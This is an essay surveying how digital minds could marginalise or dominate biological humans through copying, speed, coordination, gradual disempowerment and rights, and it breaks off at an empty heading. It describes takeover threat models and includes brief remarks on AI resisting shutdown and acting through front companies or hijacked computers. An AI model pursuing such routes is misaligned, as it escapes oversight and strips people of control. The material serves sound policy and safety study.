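# How digital minds could come to dominate biological humans, and what could prevent it

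## What digital minds are and what advantages they would have over people

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. It may be an advanced AI system, which engineers train without copying anyone's brain, or a whole brain emulation, a software copy of a particular person's brain that would think and act as that person does. Advanced AI systems already exist, but nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Economists and philosophers discuss the two together because most of the advantages that might let them outcompete biological humans would come from being software.

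In 1994 the economist Robin Hanson published an essay on what would happen to an economy in which employers could copy workers. Later writers asked more broadly whether digital minds could push biological humans out of economic and political power without a war, by being cheaper, faster and more numerous. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) surveys the properties that might make this possible. It compares minds by "optimization power", an agent's general ability to achieve its goals, rather than by intelligence alone, because allies and resources also affect what an agent can achieve. Much of the debate at the time concerned an AI that becomes overwhelmingly powerful within hours or weeks, but Sotala thought that digital minds developing over years or decades would be dangerous too.

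None of this requires digital minds to be conscious. If a system does an accountant's job for a hundredth of the salary, the accountant loses the job whether or not the system feels anything. Consciousness matters more for rights, since many people think that a being's interests count only if it can have experiences. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) assumes that a suitably built AI could be conscious, but notes that on some philosophical accounts a being can have moral status without consciousness. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) holds that an accurate enough brain emulation would be conscious, and that it is not obvious whether present AI systems are conscious to any degree. Voters, judges and legislators may well act before anyone settles the question, in which case who gets rights will depend on what people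 believe about machine consciousness.

### The advantages of being software

Copying is the most important advantage, and several of the others depend on it. A human child takes nine months to gestate and then two or three decades to become a productive worker, and raising one in the United States cost between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, according to figures Sotala quotes. A copy of a digital mind has all the original's skills immediately and costs nothing beyond the hardware that runs it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that as long as copies earn enough to cover the price of their hardware, their population could grow as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as the human population would in several centuries. Compute, the amount of calculation that available hardware can do, limits this growth.

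Exact copying also allows instant replacement. When developers produce a better version, they can delete the old one and load the new one, fully trained, onto the same machines, whereas a human profession needs a generation to turn over. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to make such deletions frequent. The advantage goes to the digital population as a whole, or to whoever owns the hardware, rather than to the deleted mind. Sotala describes a variant for emulations, in which an operator could save a worker's state when it is rested and keen, run it until it tires, then delete it and start again from the saved state.

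The case for speed starts from hardware. Computer chips cycle billions of times a second, which is millions of times the firing rate of a human neuron, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than people, given enough hardware. That last condition carries a lot of weight. A single thought may take an enormous number of cycles, and the estimate Sotala cites for running an emulation at ordinary human pace is anywhere from 10^18 to 10^25 operations a second, a range that spans a factor of ten million. Nor does adding processors bring a proportional gain. By Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed it up by

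1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

If 95% of a task can be done in parallel, a thousand processors make it only about 20 times faster, because the remaining 5% still has to happen step by step. But even a small speed advantage would help a digital mind. One that ran 10% faster than its human rival would gain more than an extra month of thinking time every year.

Digital minds would probably also be cheap to maintain. They would need no food, housing or medical care, and Shulman and Bostrom expect their hardware to cost much less than supporting a human brain and body. They imagine that the energy that sustains one person for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, a ratio of 120 to 1, but they use this example to make a moral point about scarcity, not as a forecast. Estimates for emulations vary widely, so their running cost is very uncertain. AI systems have a better chance of being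 cheap to run because their designers can use any algorithm that works, however unlike a brain it is.

Digital minds could also share knowledge more easily than people can. A human expert has to teach a skill slowly, to one class of students after another. If a digital mind's skills come in separable modules, one mind could master a skill and give the module to all the others. Copies of the same mind would also misunderstand each other less often than people do, because they would attach the same concepts to the same words.

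The most politically important advantage is the ability of copies to coordinate. The economist Mancur Olson showed in 1965 why large groups of self-interested people struggle to act together even when they all want the same thing. Each member's contribution is negligible, so each does better by leaving the effort to the rest. Copies of an AI could avoid this problem if they had what Bostrom and Shulman call "non-indexical" goals, which do not refer to the one who holds them ("that this company prosper" rather than "that I get promoted"). A thousand copies that want the company to prosper all want the same outcome, and none gains by shirking. Some might accept their own deletion for the sake of the goal, in which case laws that rely on threatening individuals with punishment would do little to deter them.

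Copies of a human being, however, might compete with one another, as a thousand copies of an ambitious lawyer would for the same partnership. Sotala concedes that easy copying might be a handicap for emulations that cooperate no better than present-day people. Bostrom and Shulman also note that an attacker could experiment on one copy until they found a psychological weakness, and then use it against every other copy.

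Sotala also considers the objection that corporations, governments and universities already have far more power than any individual, so AI would only give organisations more of what they have. He replies that an organisation can add members but cannot make them think faster, and that as it grows it becomes less efficient and easier for internal factions to capture. This seems right, but it assumes that large groups of digital minds would avoid these problems. Sotala acknowledges that all the advantages he lists depend on two unknowns: how much hardware there will be, and how easily anyone can understand and modify a mind. Copying and speed depend mostly on hardware. Transferable skills and perfect cooperation depend on minds being modifiable. Both will come slowly if general intelligence turns out to be a messy collection of specialised tricks.

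### Hanson's scenario of a copied workforce

Hanson used these ideas to describe a whole society in *The Age of Em* (2016), which applies standard economics and social science to the assumption that brain emulation arrives before any other kind of human-level AI. In this scenario, employers copy the most productive emulated people, or "ems", in huge numbers, and competition among the copies holds their wages near what it costs to run them. A typical em thinks about a thousand times faster than a human, so an eight-hour human workday feels to it like eleven months. Most ems are short-lived copies made for one task. They live in a few hot, dense cities and work largely in virtual reality, and their economy may double every month. The era might last a year or two of calendar time. Biological humans no longer work, and those who own a stake in the em economy live off their investments.

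Hanson's prediction that humans would retire on investment income is his most disputed. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, a review in Scientific American, called it too optimistic because minds so much smarter than their investors would find a way to take that income, leaving people to survive only on charity. The reviewer also feared that ems might not be conscious. The economist Bryan Caplan called monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim" and predicted that employers would copy the most docile humans they could find. Hanson rejected both criticisms.

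Contrary to the book's premise, the first digital workers are not copied people, because AI has advanced very quickly and emulation has not arrived. Hanson's reasoning about wages and population still holds fairly well, since it depends on minds being copied and not on where they came from. His predictions about what ems would want are much less safe to apply to AI, because they assume human motives.

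### What AI systems could already do in late 2026

Developers can already make exact copies of an AI system, run thousands of them at once, and switch them all to a new version on the day of its release. These copies share only some of their knowledge. Each starts with everything the model learned in training, but information that one copy gains during a task reaches the others only if that copy passes it on.

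An experiment at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives an idea of how far coordination between AI agents has come. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents, which are copies of a model that work through a task step by step using software tools. The team wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form that a computer can check line by line. It finished in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering it, while a researcher and a few dozen agents had needed 11 days in September 2026. The new proof was also one-seventh as long as the September one. However, Anthropic gave the team 47 smaller results from the September proof and a list of 60 statements to establish along the way, and Martin calls it a toy experiment.

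Even though the agents were identical models, they still needed a way to organize their work. One acted as lead and 999 as helpers, and they used a shared database to claim tasks and leave each other notes. In early attempts at the September proof, agents had lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large teams of this kind will bring dramatic gains in what AI can do.

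The most widely cited measure of how much a single AI system can do alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes half the time. A 24-hour horizon would mean that a model succeeds half the time at tasks that take a skilled person three eight-hour working days. In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the abilities that matter for AI research are still improving fast and are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, and that the November 2026 update, which added much longer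 tasks, showed some abilities still growing exponentially.

A three-day time horizon would not mean that a model could do three days of anyone's job. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and equal steps on its scale are not equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models also do worse where success is a matter of judgement. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability and its staff judged none of the results useful. The research group Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that lead its index of AI capability, tasks from its staff's real work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026) in *How good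 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* People still have better judgement than AI for now, but they will not catch up with it in copying or replacement.

### Domination, and what it is not

A digital mind could outperform people without dominating them. The usual account of domination comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that one party dominates another when it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make, even if it never does. Pettit's standard case is the slave of a kindly master. The master never gives a harsh order and the slave does much as he likes, but only with the master's permission, so he has to keep the master in a good mood. On this view, the slave is unfree even though nobody ever interferes with him.

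Someone can also interfere with a person without dominating them. In a later book, Pettit gives the example of someone who hands a friend the key to the drinks cupboard, with instructions to return it only at a day's notice. A friend who refuses to return the key sooner is interfering with the owner, but on terms that the owner set and can change. For Pettit, power is dominating when the person subject to it does not control it.

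The definition distinguishes domination from marginalisation, extinction and ordinary inequality, which are easily confused with it. Marginalisation means losing income, votes or influence until one's choices no longer affect large outcomes. Hanson's retired investors are marginalised, even if they live comfortably. Whether they are also dominated depends on whether the ems could take their assets at will, which is the underlying disagreement between Hanson and the *Scientific American* reviewer. Neither condition implies extinction, though dominated people have no guarantee against it. Ordinary inequality may not involve domination, since a billionaire can be richer than a neighbour without having the neighbour in their power if the courts hold both to the same law.

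Pettit adds that only an agent, whether a person or an organised group, can dominate. If people lost their influence through a market, a system that nobody directs, they would be marginalised but not dominated. Much of the worry about AI concerns undirected losses like this, which may need a different remedy from domination.

Digital minds, or the people who control them, could gain power over biological humans in three main ways. They could do people's work better, so that employers and governments stop needing people, who then lose their bargaining power. They could control information, deciding what people see and what they can check. Or they could manipulate people directly, changing their beliefs and desires in ways that bypass their judgement.

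### Servants, self-determining minds and owners

Who ends up with power depends heavily on what digital minds want. A willing digital servant wants no rights and does not object to being owned or to its owner switching it off. A self-determining digital mind wants freedom, pay and rights. A faithful emulation of a human being would almost certainly be self-determining, because the original was. It is less certain which kind an AI system would be, since its makers have some influence over what it wants. The distinction may also blur if a servant's preferences change over time.

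Willing servants seem safer for biological humans, but they raise a moral problem. Bostrom and Shulman do not think it is generally wrong to design an AI with particular motives, but they consider consent a poor safeguard when someone has engineered it, or when one unusually compliant mind can be copied to create an enormous exploited underclass. Giving self-determining minds what they ask for, by contrast, could leave people outnumbered. Some of these minds might also be super-beneficiaries, beings that get far more well-being from the same resources than a human can, and might claim a larger share for that reason.

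It also matters whom an AI acts for. A person or company that owns willing AI servants collects what they earn and directs what they do, and so gains the advantages of their speed, numbers and unity. An AI that acts for itself keeps those advantages, and it may not need anyone's permission to do so. Sotala mentions that one could work through a front company or take over other people's computers. Nor would it have to want rights, since a system with no welfare could still pursue goals that its owner never set. The two cases may feel much alike to someone who owns no AI, because a firm with a million obedient digital workers could have the same unchecked power over that person's job, news and government as a million digital minds acting for themselves. In the firm's case, the human owners would be the ones dominating, by Pettit's definition.

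## The view that people lose influence because they are no longer needed

Governments treat people well partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies do so partly because they need staff and customers. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence that would follow, without a sudden takeover, if AI replaced people in the economy, the state and culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named the idea and gives the fullest account of it.

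On this view, people keep large institutions working in their favour in two ways: through deliberate actions such as voting, striking and boycotting, and simply by being useful. Its proponents think usefulness matters more. Every modern state and economy so far has needed people, so it is hard to tell how much people's good treatment depends on that need. The argument requires only that AI becomes the cheaper or better choice for most roles, and that managers, ministers and consumers keep choosing it. It does not require AI systems to seek power or disobey anyone.

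*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), published the same month, describes a similar danger in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. Carvalho, an Oxford economist, calls this a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, whereas Kulveit and colleagues think present incentives lead to it.

### What has kept institutions responsive to people

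People have economic influence as both workers and customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, has stayed near 60% for over a century. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and can afford it because they earn a wage too. If AI did the work, most people would lose their income and with it their influence as customers. Strikes would also no longer put pressure on employers. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and people moved to others, but an AI that could do almost any mental work could take the new jobs as well. Economists disagree about how far wages would fall.

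Kulveit and colleagues expect some of this loss of influence to start before AI is good enough to replace anyone. A student who thinks AI will soon do accounting has less reason to study it, and a firm has less reason to train accountants, so there are fewer skilled people available when employers choose between people and AI. Employers also have to pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for human staff, but they have few equivalent obligations when they use AI.

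In the milder outcome, people live well on investments or state payments, but the economy increasingly serves purposes other than theirs. They would be marginalised like the retired investors in Hanson's scenario. In the harsher outcome, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and some people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is very rich.

States have needed people for money, force and administration. Kulveit and colleagues draw on the historian Charles Tilly, who argued that rulers who relied on their subjects for taxes and military service had to give them something in return. The need for educated workers and willing soldiers encouraged states to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could end the state's dependence on people in each of these areas, even if elections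 continued. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages, and surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could do much of the work of police and soldiers. AI systems might also draft and interpret laws too complicated for any citizen to follow.

Culture is the hardest of the three to assess. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas and customs as competing to spread from person to person. Until now, ideas have needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined the communities holding it tended to die out with them. This roughly limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems produced most of what people read and watched, and communicated largely with each other, an idea could survive without benefiting people.

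One cited example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile persona that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then take on the persona after a few lines of prompting. But people did most of the spreading, so Sydney is weak evidence that a culture could do without them.

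In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the theory, Davidson (2025) objects that people with money would still decide what to watch and read, and would copy those who were visibly flourishing. This is reasonable, but culture also shapes people's tastes, so whoever produces most of it has some influence over what the audience will want next.

### How losing influence in one area could cost people influence in another

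Losing economic influence would matter less if voters could make the government restore it. But Kulveit and colleagues argue that wealth can also influence law and public opinion, which can in turn affect who holds wealth.

Suppose a large insurer replaces most of its claims staff with AI. The money it used to pay in wages now goes partly to its shareholders and partly to the company that supplies the AI. Both spend some of it on lobbyists and campaign donations to defeat a bill that would require a human to review every refused claim, and on advertising that presents human review as slow and error-prone. The AI company may even own the platform where people debate the bill, since most of the largest social media sites belong to companies that have invested heavily in advanced AI. The claims staff would have lobbied for the bill, but their union has lost its members' dues and has nobody to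 call out on strike. The bill fails, other insurers replace their staff too, and the companies have more to spend on fighting the next bill. Eventually the government gets so much of its revenue from AI companies that ministers avoid offending them even when nobody lobbies.

Industries have done much of this before. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its wealth to influence policy and public attitudes. They do not mention that governments later taxed cigarettes and banned advertising despite this influence, and that smoking fell. Those governments may have acted because they still depended on voters and workers. If so, the loop is much easier to break early, while people still have other sources of influence.

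Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would not solve the problem, because citizens would come to depend on the state for their living just as the state stopped depending on them for revenue. The state would therefore gain economic leverage over them.

### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make the argument about the state by analogy with the "resource curse", economists' term for the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and stay poorer than countries with more varied economies. A government that lives by selling oil earns little extra from educating its people, so it may build the road from the oilfield to the port and not much else. Drago and Laine expect income from AI to affect governments and companies in the same way, but more strongly. An oil state still needs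 people to run the wells and guard the palace, and it has a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out.

Actual oil states vary widely in how well they provide for their people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand live births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Drago and Laine take this comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. An autocrat with AI surveillance and cheap autonomous drones might have less reason to fear a revolt.

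Norway is the more important case because it stayed democratic even though it gets about 30% of its state revenue from oil. Its national fund holds over $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine also cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. The institutions a country had when the money arrived seem to have mattered more than where the money came from. This is encouraging because many leading AI companies are based in established democracies.

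Drago and Laine are more cautious. Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had an honest and capable civil service, which few countries can match. Norway is also an incomplete test, because most of its revenue came from sources other than oil, and its police, soldiers and officials were all human. No oil state has been able to do without people altogether, so the comparison with oil states cannot show whether a democracy would survive if its government could.

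### Could people stop it?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects that the theory includes every feedback that makes matters worse and none that would slow them down. People act on what they expect to happen. If depositors believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money, and even a sound bank fails. Similarly, the expectation that AI will make people unnecessary could lead to mass opposition long before it comes true. Jedlička calls this kind of social break a "social singularity". The idea is still worrying, because it replaces a slow decline with the possibility of serious conflict.

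Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to weaken. Ministers would rely on AI to advise them and write their laws, and security services could use it to detect a protest movement before it grew. A country that held back might also fall behind its rivals. This mostly describes a late stage. At present people have both votes and economic weight, and pensioners have plenty of political influence without working, though they have the advantage that the workers who support them expect to grow old too. So a lot depends on whether enough people object while they still have leverage. Davidson thinks the slow pace would help, because people could watch the problem develop and respond with much better knowledge than they have now. But people may not notice a slow loss, particularly if their incomes are rising.

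Davidson accepts that people would stop earning wages, but his main objection is that he sees no reason why the money would go to AI. If AI systems are not paid, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human and can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems are paid, competition may keep their wages as low as those of Hanson's ems, and governments could tax whatever is left. Davidson therefore expects power to pass to a small number of owners, executives and officials. If developers learn to make AI "aligned", so that it reliably does what the people in charge of it want, he guesses that all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

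One reply is that ownership lasts only as long as courts and police enforce it, so owners would depend on a state that might itself run on AI. Another is that people can lose power even from a strong starting position, as English landowners did to entrepreneurs in the industrial revolution, an example Kulveit and colleagues take from the writer Beren Millidge. A third is that a person can remain in charge in name only, like the British monarch. But the landowners lost to other people, and British kings gave up their powers largely because of rebellion or the threat of it. Neither case shows owners gradually losing control of property that obeys them, and on this point Davidson seems to be right. Even so, the owners could then dominate people who own nothing.

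Davidson also argues that truthful and very capable AI advisers would warn leaders who were about to lose power, and that the leaders would act. Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems is not enough, because each one could follow its instructions properly while the combined result moved away from what people want. A warning does not by itself solve a collective problem. For example, one company might tell its AI to make the company as strong as possible, while a rival adds the condition that people must stay in charge. If that condition puts the rival at a disadvantage, the first company wins, even if both boards have heard the same warning. Davidson answers that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and that they deal with each other repeatedly, which gives each a reason to keep an agreement.

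People might also not want to hear the truth. Trying to make the best case for the theory, Davidson imagines about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. Their customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term risks. Some companies still sell truthful AI, but most people take its warnings as an attack on their status. Davidson found this version more convincing than expected, though still less worrying than AI that seeks power.

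Relying on an adviser may have a cost of its own. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a person who keeps consulting an AI, and defines the person's loss at time *t* as

loss(*t*) = *V*(alone) − E[*V*(*t*)].

Here *V*(alone) is what the person could have achieved with no adviser, and E[*V*(*t*)] is what they can expect to achieve after relying on one until time *t*. Both are measured against the goals the person had at the start. Under the model's assumptions, the more influence the adviser gains, the less the person could achieve by ignoring the advice, even though their goals have not changed. A benevolent adviser offsets some of this loss, and a fixed limit on the adviser's influence caps the part of the loss that comes from reliance. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that people could become less able to act for themselves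 even while the advice was good.

### What researchers have observed so far

The most detailed evidence from workplaces is in *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026), a study by an MIT working group. They interviewed technical leaders, managers and workers at more than 20 companies in healthcare and life sciences, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and property. Google's Digital Future Initiative helped fund the study.

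At companies that had introduced generative AI, workers were moving from doing tasks to supervising them. Some customer service staff, for example, now oversee a chatbot's conversations instead of talking to customers. Armstrong and Shah compare this to how autopilots changed flying in the 1950s. They found that some tools lowered the skills a job requires, while others demanded as much expertise as before or more. Supervisory jobs also vary widely in quality. Nuclear plant operators have interesting, well-paid jobs, while people who mind factory machines often earn less.

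The study gives the theory only limited support. As the theory predicts, people are handing over the execution of tasks, but the more mature projects often needed the cooperation of staff who knew the work well. Companies also used the technology in very different ways, so Armstrong and Shah conclude that employers have a lot of choice about its effects. This counts against the idea that competition already forces every firm to make the same choices. However, the choice belongs mainly to employers. The study also covers only the early experiments of large companies, so it cannot show what they will do with AI that needs much less supervision.

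People may also become worse at supervising AI over time. According to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in August 2026 that people who must approve one AI action after another may stop paying attention, and that long periods of automation may weaken the skills they need to supervise.

Researchers have also looked for signs of lost influence in private life. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the first systematic large-scale analysis of disempowerment in real conversations with AI assistants, found cases in which assistants wrote complete scripts for personal decisions involving users' values, and users appeared to follow them word for word. Some users treated the AI as an authority. Conversations with the potential to disempower users became more common over time in user feedback data, but the researchers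 could not tell why.

A society-wide loss of control remains a forecast, and Kulveit and colleagues give no date or probability for it. They have not softened their position, and called the conference version of their paper *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). To test the forecast, they propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, and AI's role in writing laws and policy.

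Even a sharp rise in these figures would not prove that people will lose power permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating decisions does not by itself make people permanently powerless, because they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how people would lose all of these. In the companies that Armstrong and Shah studied, employers still decided which AI tools to expand and which to drop.

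## The view that digital minds with rights would outnumber and outbid people

Gradual disempowerment could happen even if no AI system ever had rights. Shulman and Bostrom describe how people could also lose power by treating digital minds fairly. If a digital mind's interests count as much as a human's, equal treatment seems to entitle it to a vote and a share of any public income. But societies developed the principle of equal treatment for beings who take about two decades to raise and all cost roughly the same to keep alive. If digital minds can multiply quickly and live on very little, equal treatment would give them most of the votes and most of the public money without anyone breaking a law or wishing people harm.

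### What equal treatment would do to incomes and votes

A common proposal for a world in which AI does most of the work is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone out of taxes. Suppose, as an illustration, that a fund pays out a fixed $100 trillion a year in equal shares. With 8 billion people and *N* digital minds, each share is

$100 trillion / (8 billion + *N*).

With no digital minds, each person gets $12,500. Once a trillion digital minds qualify, each person and each digital mind gets about $99. That might keep a digital mind running for a year, but no human could live on it.

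A real fund would probably grow, because a government could tax the large output of a trillion digital workers. To keep paying everyone $12,500, though, it would have to grow 126-fold, then roughly double each time the digital population doubled. Shulman and Bostrom expect that population to grow until natural resources run short and wages fall towards the cost of running a digital mind, which may be too little for a human to survive on. More people would then need public support just as the number of digital claimants became, in their words, "effectively insatiable".

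One reply is that a government could pay humans more because they need more. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a critique written for the research group Arb Research, points out that many countries pay disability benefits and few people think this discriminates against everyone else. In the example, the government could give each person $6,000 and still have $52 left for each digital mind. This answers the charge of unfairness but not the problem of growth. If the digital population doubled again, each digital mind would get $26. If it kept growing, the government would eventually have to cut the human payment or let digital minds go without. The critique also objects that Shulman and Bostrom give little evidence that supporting digital minds will be cheap. If it is expensive, the number of digital minds will grow more slowly.

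Voting has a similar problem. Suppose one million digital minds have the vote and their number doubles every year. After nine years there would be 512 million of them, still only 6% of the combined population. After 13 years there would be 8.2 billion, more than the 8 billion people alive today. With a majority of the votes, they could change the property laws as well as the basic income, so people who had planned to live on their investments would not be safe either.

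People could avoid this by giving themselves special privileges, an option Shulman and Bostrom take seriously. States already help their own citizens much more than they help poorer foreigners. But people once defended slavery and racial oppression by claiming a similar privilege for their own kind. Saying that people owe more to members of their own community wouldn't be enough to justify the privileges either, because a digital mind that has worked in someone's office for years may be closer to them than a stranger on another continent. Limits on copying, or on the votes of copies, might be easier to defend, and they are among the main proposed remedies.

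### Super-beneficiaries

A government that gave money to whoever would benefit most from it might favour digital minds even more than one that paid equal shares. Super-beneficiaries would have the strongest claim, because they would get much more well-being than humans from the same resources. The idea goes back to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a "utility monster" that gains more from every sacrifice than the victims lose. He used it to argue against utilitarianism, the theory that people should maximise total well-being. Shulman and Bostrom think that such beings could one day exist and would be a problem for most other moral views too, since most people think that need and benefit matter when resources are scarce.

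They list nine ways in which digital minds could reach this level. Copying, low running costs and speed are the simplest. A mind that ran a thousand times faster than a human would live through a thousand subjective years in each calendar year, so an extra year of life would give it far more experience than it would give a human.

Designers might also create minds that enjoy life more. Boredom and satiety limit human pleasure, and a digital mind might have neither. It might also feel pleasures more intense than any human can. Shulman and Bostrom give an evolutionary argument for this. A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of ever having offspring, while no single meal improves those chances nearly as much, so evolution would have favored making the worst pain stronger than the best pleasure. A designer could make the best pleasure as strong as the worst pain.

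Other paths depend on what well-being is. If it is getting what one wants, designers could create minds that want very little, such as for someone to press a particular red button at least once. They might also create minds with extremely strong desires, although there is no agreed way to compare the strength of two minds' desires. If well-being consists of things like knowledge, friendship and achievement, a digital mind that never lost motivation could have more of them. The last path is through size, since the most efficient mind could be much larger or smaller than a human one and is unlikely to be exactly the same size.

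Some of these paths are doubtful. *Questions about and Objections* points out that copying does not belong on the list, because a large population can have high total well-being without any member being unusually good at turning resources into well-being. It also suggests that a mind that never tired of a pleasure might keep repeating it and be unable to function. These are good objections, but they do not affect the income and voting examples, which assume only that a digital mind counts as much as a person. Super-beneficiaries would mainly make it harder to defend paying humans more on the grounds of need.

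### Why anyone would build minds that want rights

The argument so far assumes that digital minds receive rights, which they are most likely to press for if they are self-determining. People have several reasons to build such minds. A company might build them because its customers want a digital friend with wishes of its own rather than one that exists to please them. Nearly one in five Americans aged 18 to 29 already reports an "ongoing personal friendship" with a chatbot, according to The Economist's *Could artificial intelligence become conscious*. A widow who commissioned a digital copy of her husband might find it unconvincing if it did not mind being switched off. Other people might upload their own minds to live longer.

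It could also happen by accident. An AI agent with a long-term goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not achieve that goal once it was off. If willing servants can change their preferences, they might also come to value independence after many rounds of copying and retraining.

### How digital minds could get rights

Sympathy is the most direct route. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a scenario in which many people come to think of their robots as friends, and campaigners argue that society is treating robots as a slave race. More and more jurisdictions give certain robots the same legal rights as humans. Meanwhile, some politicians all but promise to do whatever their AI advisers recommend, and the economy improves. AI systems later gain individual rights in some countries and run for office. The scenario is a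 story, not a forecast, but it illustrates how AI systems could have a lot of political influence before they could vote.

Courts could also extend rights before any legislature had debated them. Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, expects AI to gain some form of personhood eventually, because law develops by analogy and corporations already have rights that a lawyer could cite as precedent. Judges have been reluctant to extend personhood to animals, which cannot argue their own case as a digital mind could. The New York Court of Appeals refused to recognise an elephant called Happy as a legal person, although Sebo (2025), in *Insects, AI Systems, and the Future*, describes two powerful dissents. Sebo also notes that many people opposed such cases because they feared where a first exception would lead.

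The route through convenience is furthest along. Delaware is considering a new kind of company, run by an AI agent, that could sign contracts, own property and be sued. These companies would operate in a supervised trial (Stan, 2026, *Delaware AIC*). The aim is to let AI do business, whether or not it has feelings. The plan was still a proposal in November (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*), but it had already met resistance in Washington. James Comer, chairman of the House Oversight Committee, demanded documents about it in October (TechSpot, 2026, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*).

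In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that granting AI almost any rights, including those of a machine-run company, would lead to further rights and eventually to human disempowerment. They think that only a being with a unified, lasting consciousness should count as a person in the way a human does, and that present AI systems are unlikely to be conscious. But corporations have owned property for centuries without getting the vote, so granting one kind of right does not automatically lead to granting another.

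How easily digital minds' rights could be reversed also depends on the kind of personhood they are given. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, distinguish corporate persons, which the state creates and can dissolve, from natural persons, whose basic rights it must recognise and cannot take away. Rights granted for convenience would probably be of the corporate kind, and so much easier to reverse than rights granted out of sympathy. Alexander and Simon argue that even an AI with the rights of a natural person could lawfully be suspended if it became dangerous, much as the law allows quarantine and detention before trial. Suspension might stop a violent takeover, but it would not help much against digital minds that had gained power by working and voting, since they would have done nothing to justify it.

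### From rights to domination

Once digital minds could own property and refuse work, they, not their makers, would keep the money they earned. They could buy shares, start companies and hire each other. If they could also vote, a bloc of tireless, committed campaigners could dominate a party long before digital minds were a majority of voters. A digital majority could eventually control the army and the police through ordinary elections.

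All this could happen even if digital minds had the same values as people. Public health services already refuse to pay for some drugs because the money would do more good for other patients, and they do this without contempt for those who lose out. Digital voters might think about humans in a similar way. If the land and energy that supported one person could support a hundred digital minds, even emulations of kind and reasonable people might decide to spend less on humans, or to let the human population shrink. Whether it would be wrong to replace people in this way is a separate question.

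Digital voters might instead be generous, out of gratitude or because supporting people would take only a small share of a much richer economy. But people would then depend on the goodwill of a majority they could not outvote, much like Pettit's slave with the kindly master. Unlike a market, a digital electorate with its own government could dominate people in Pettit's sense.

### What experts expect the public to accept

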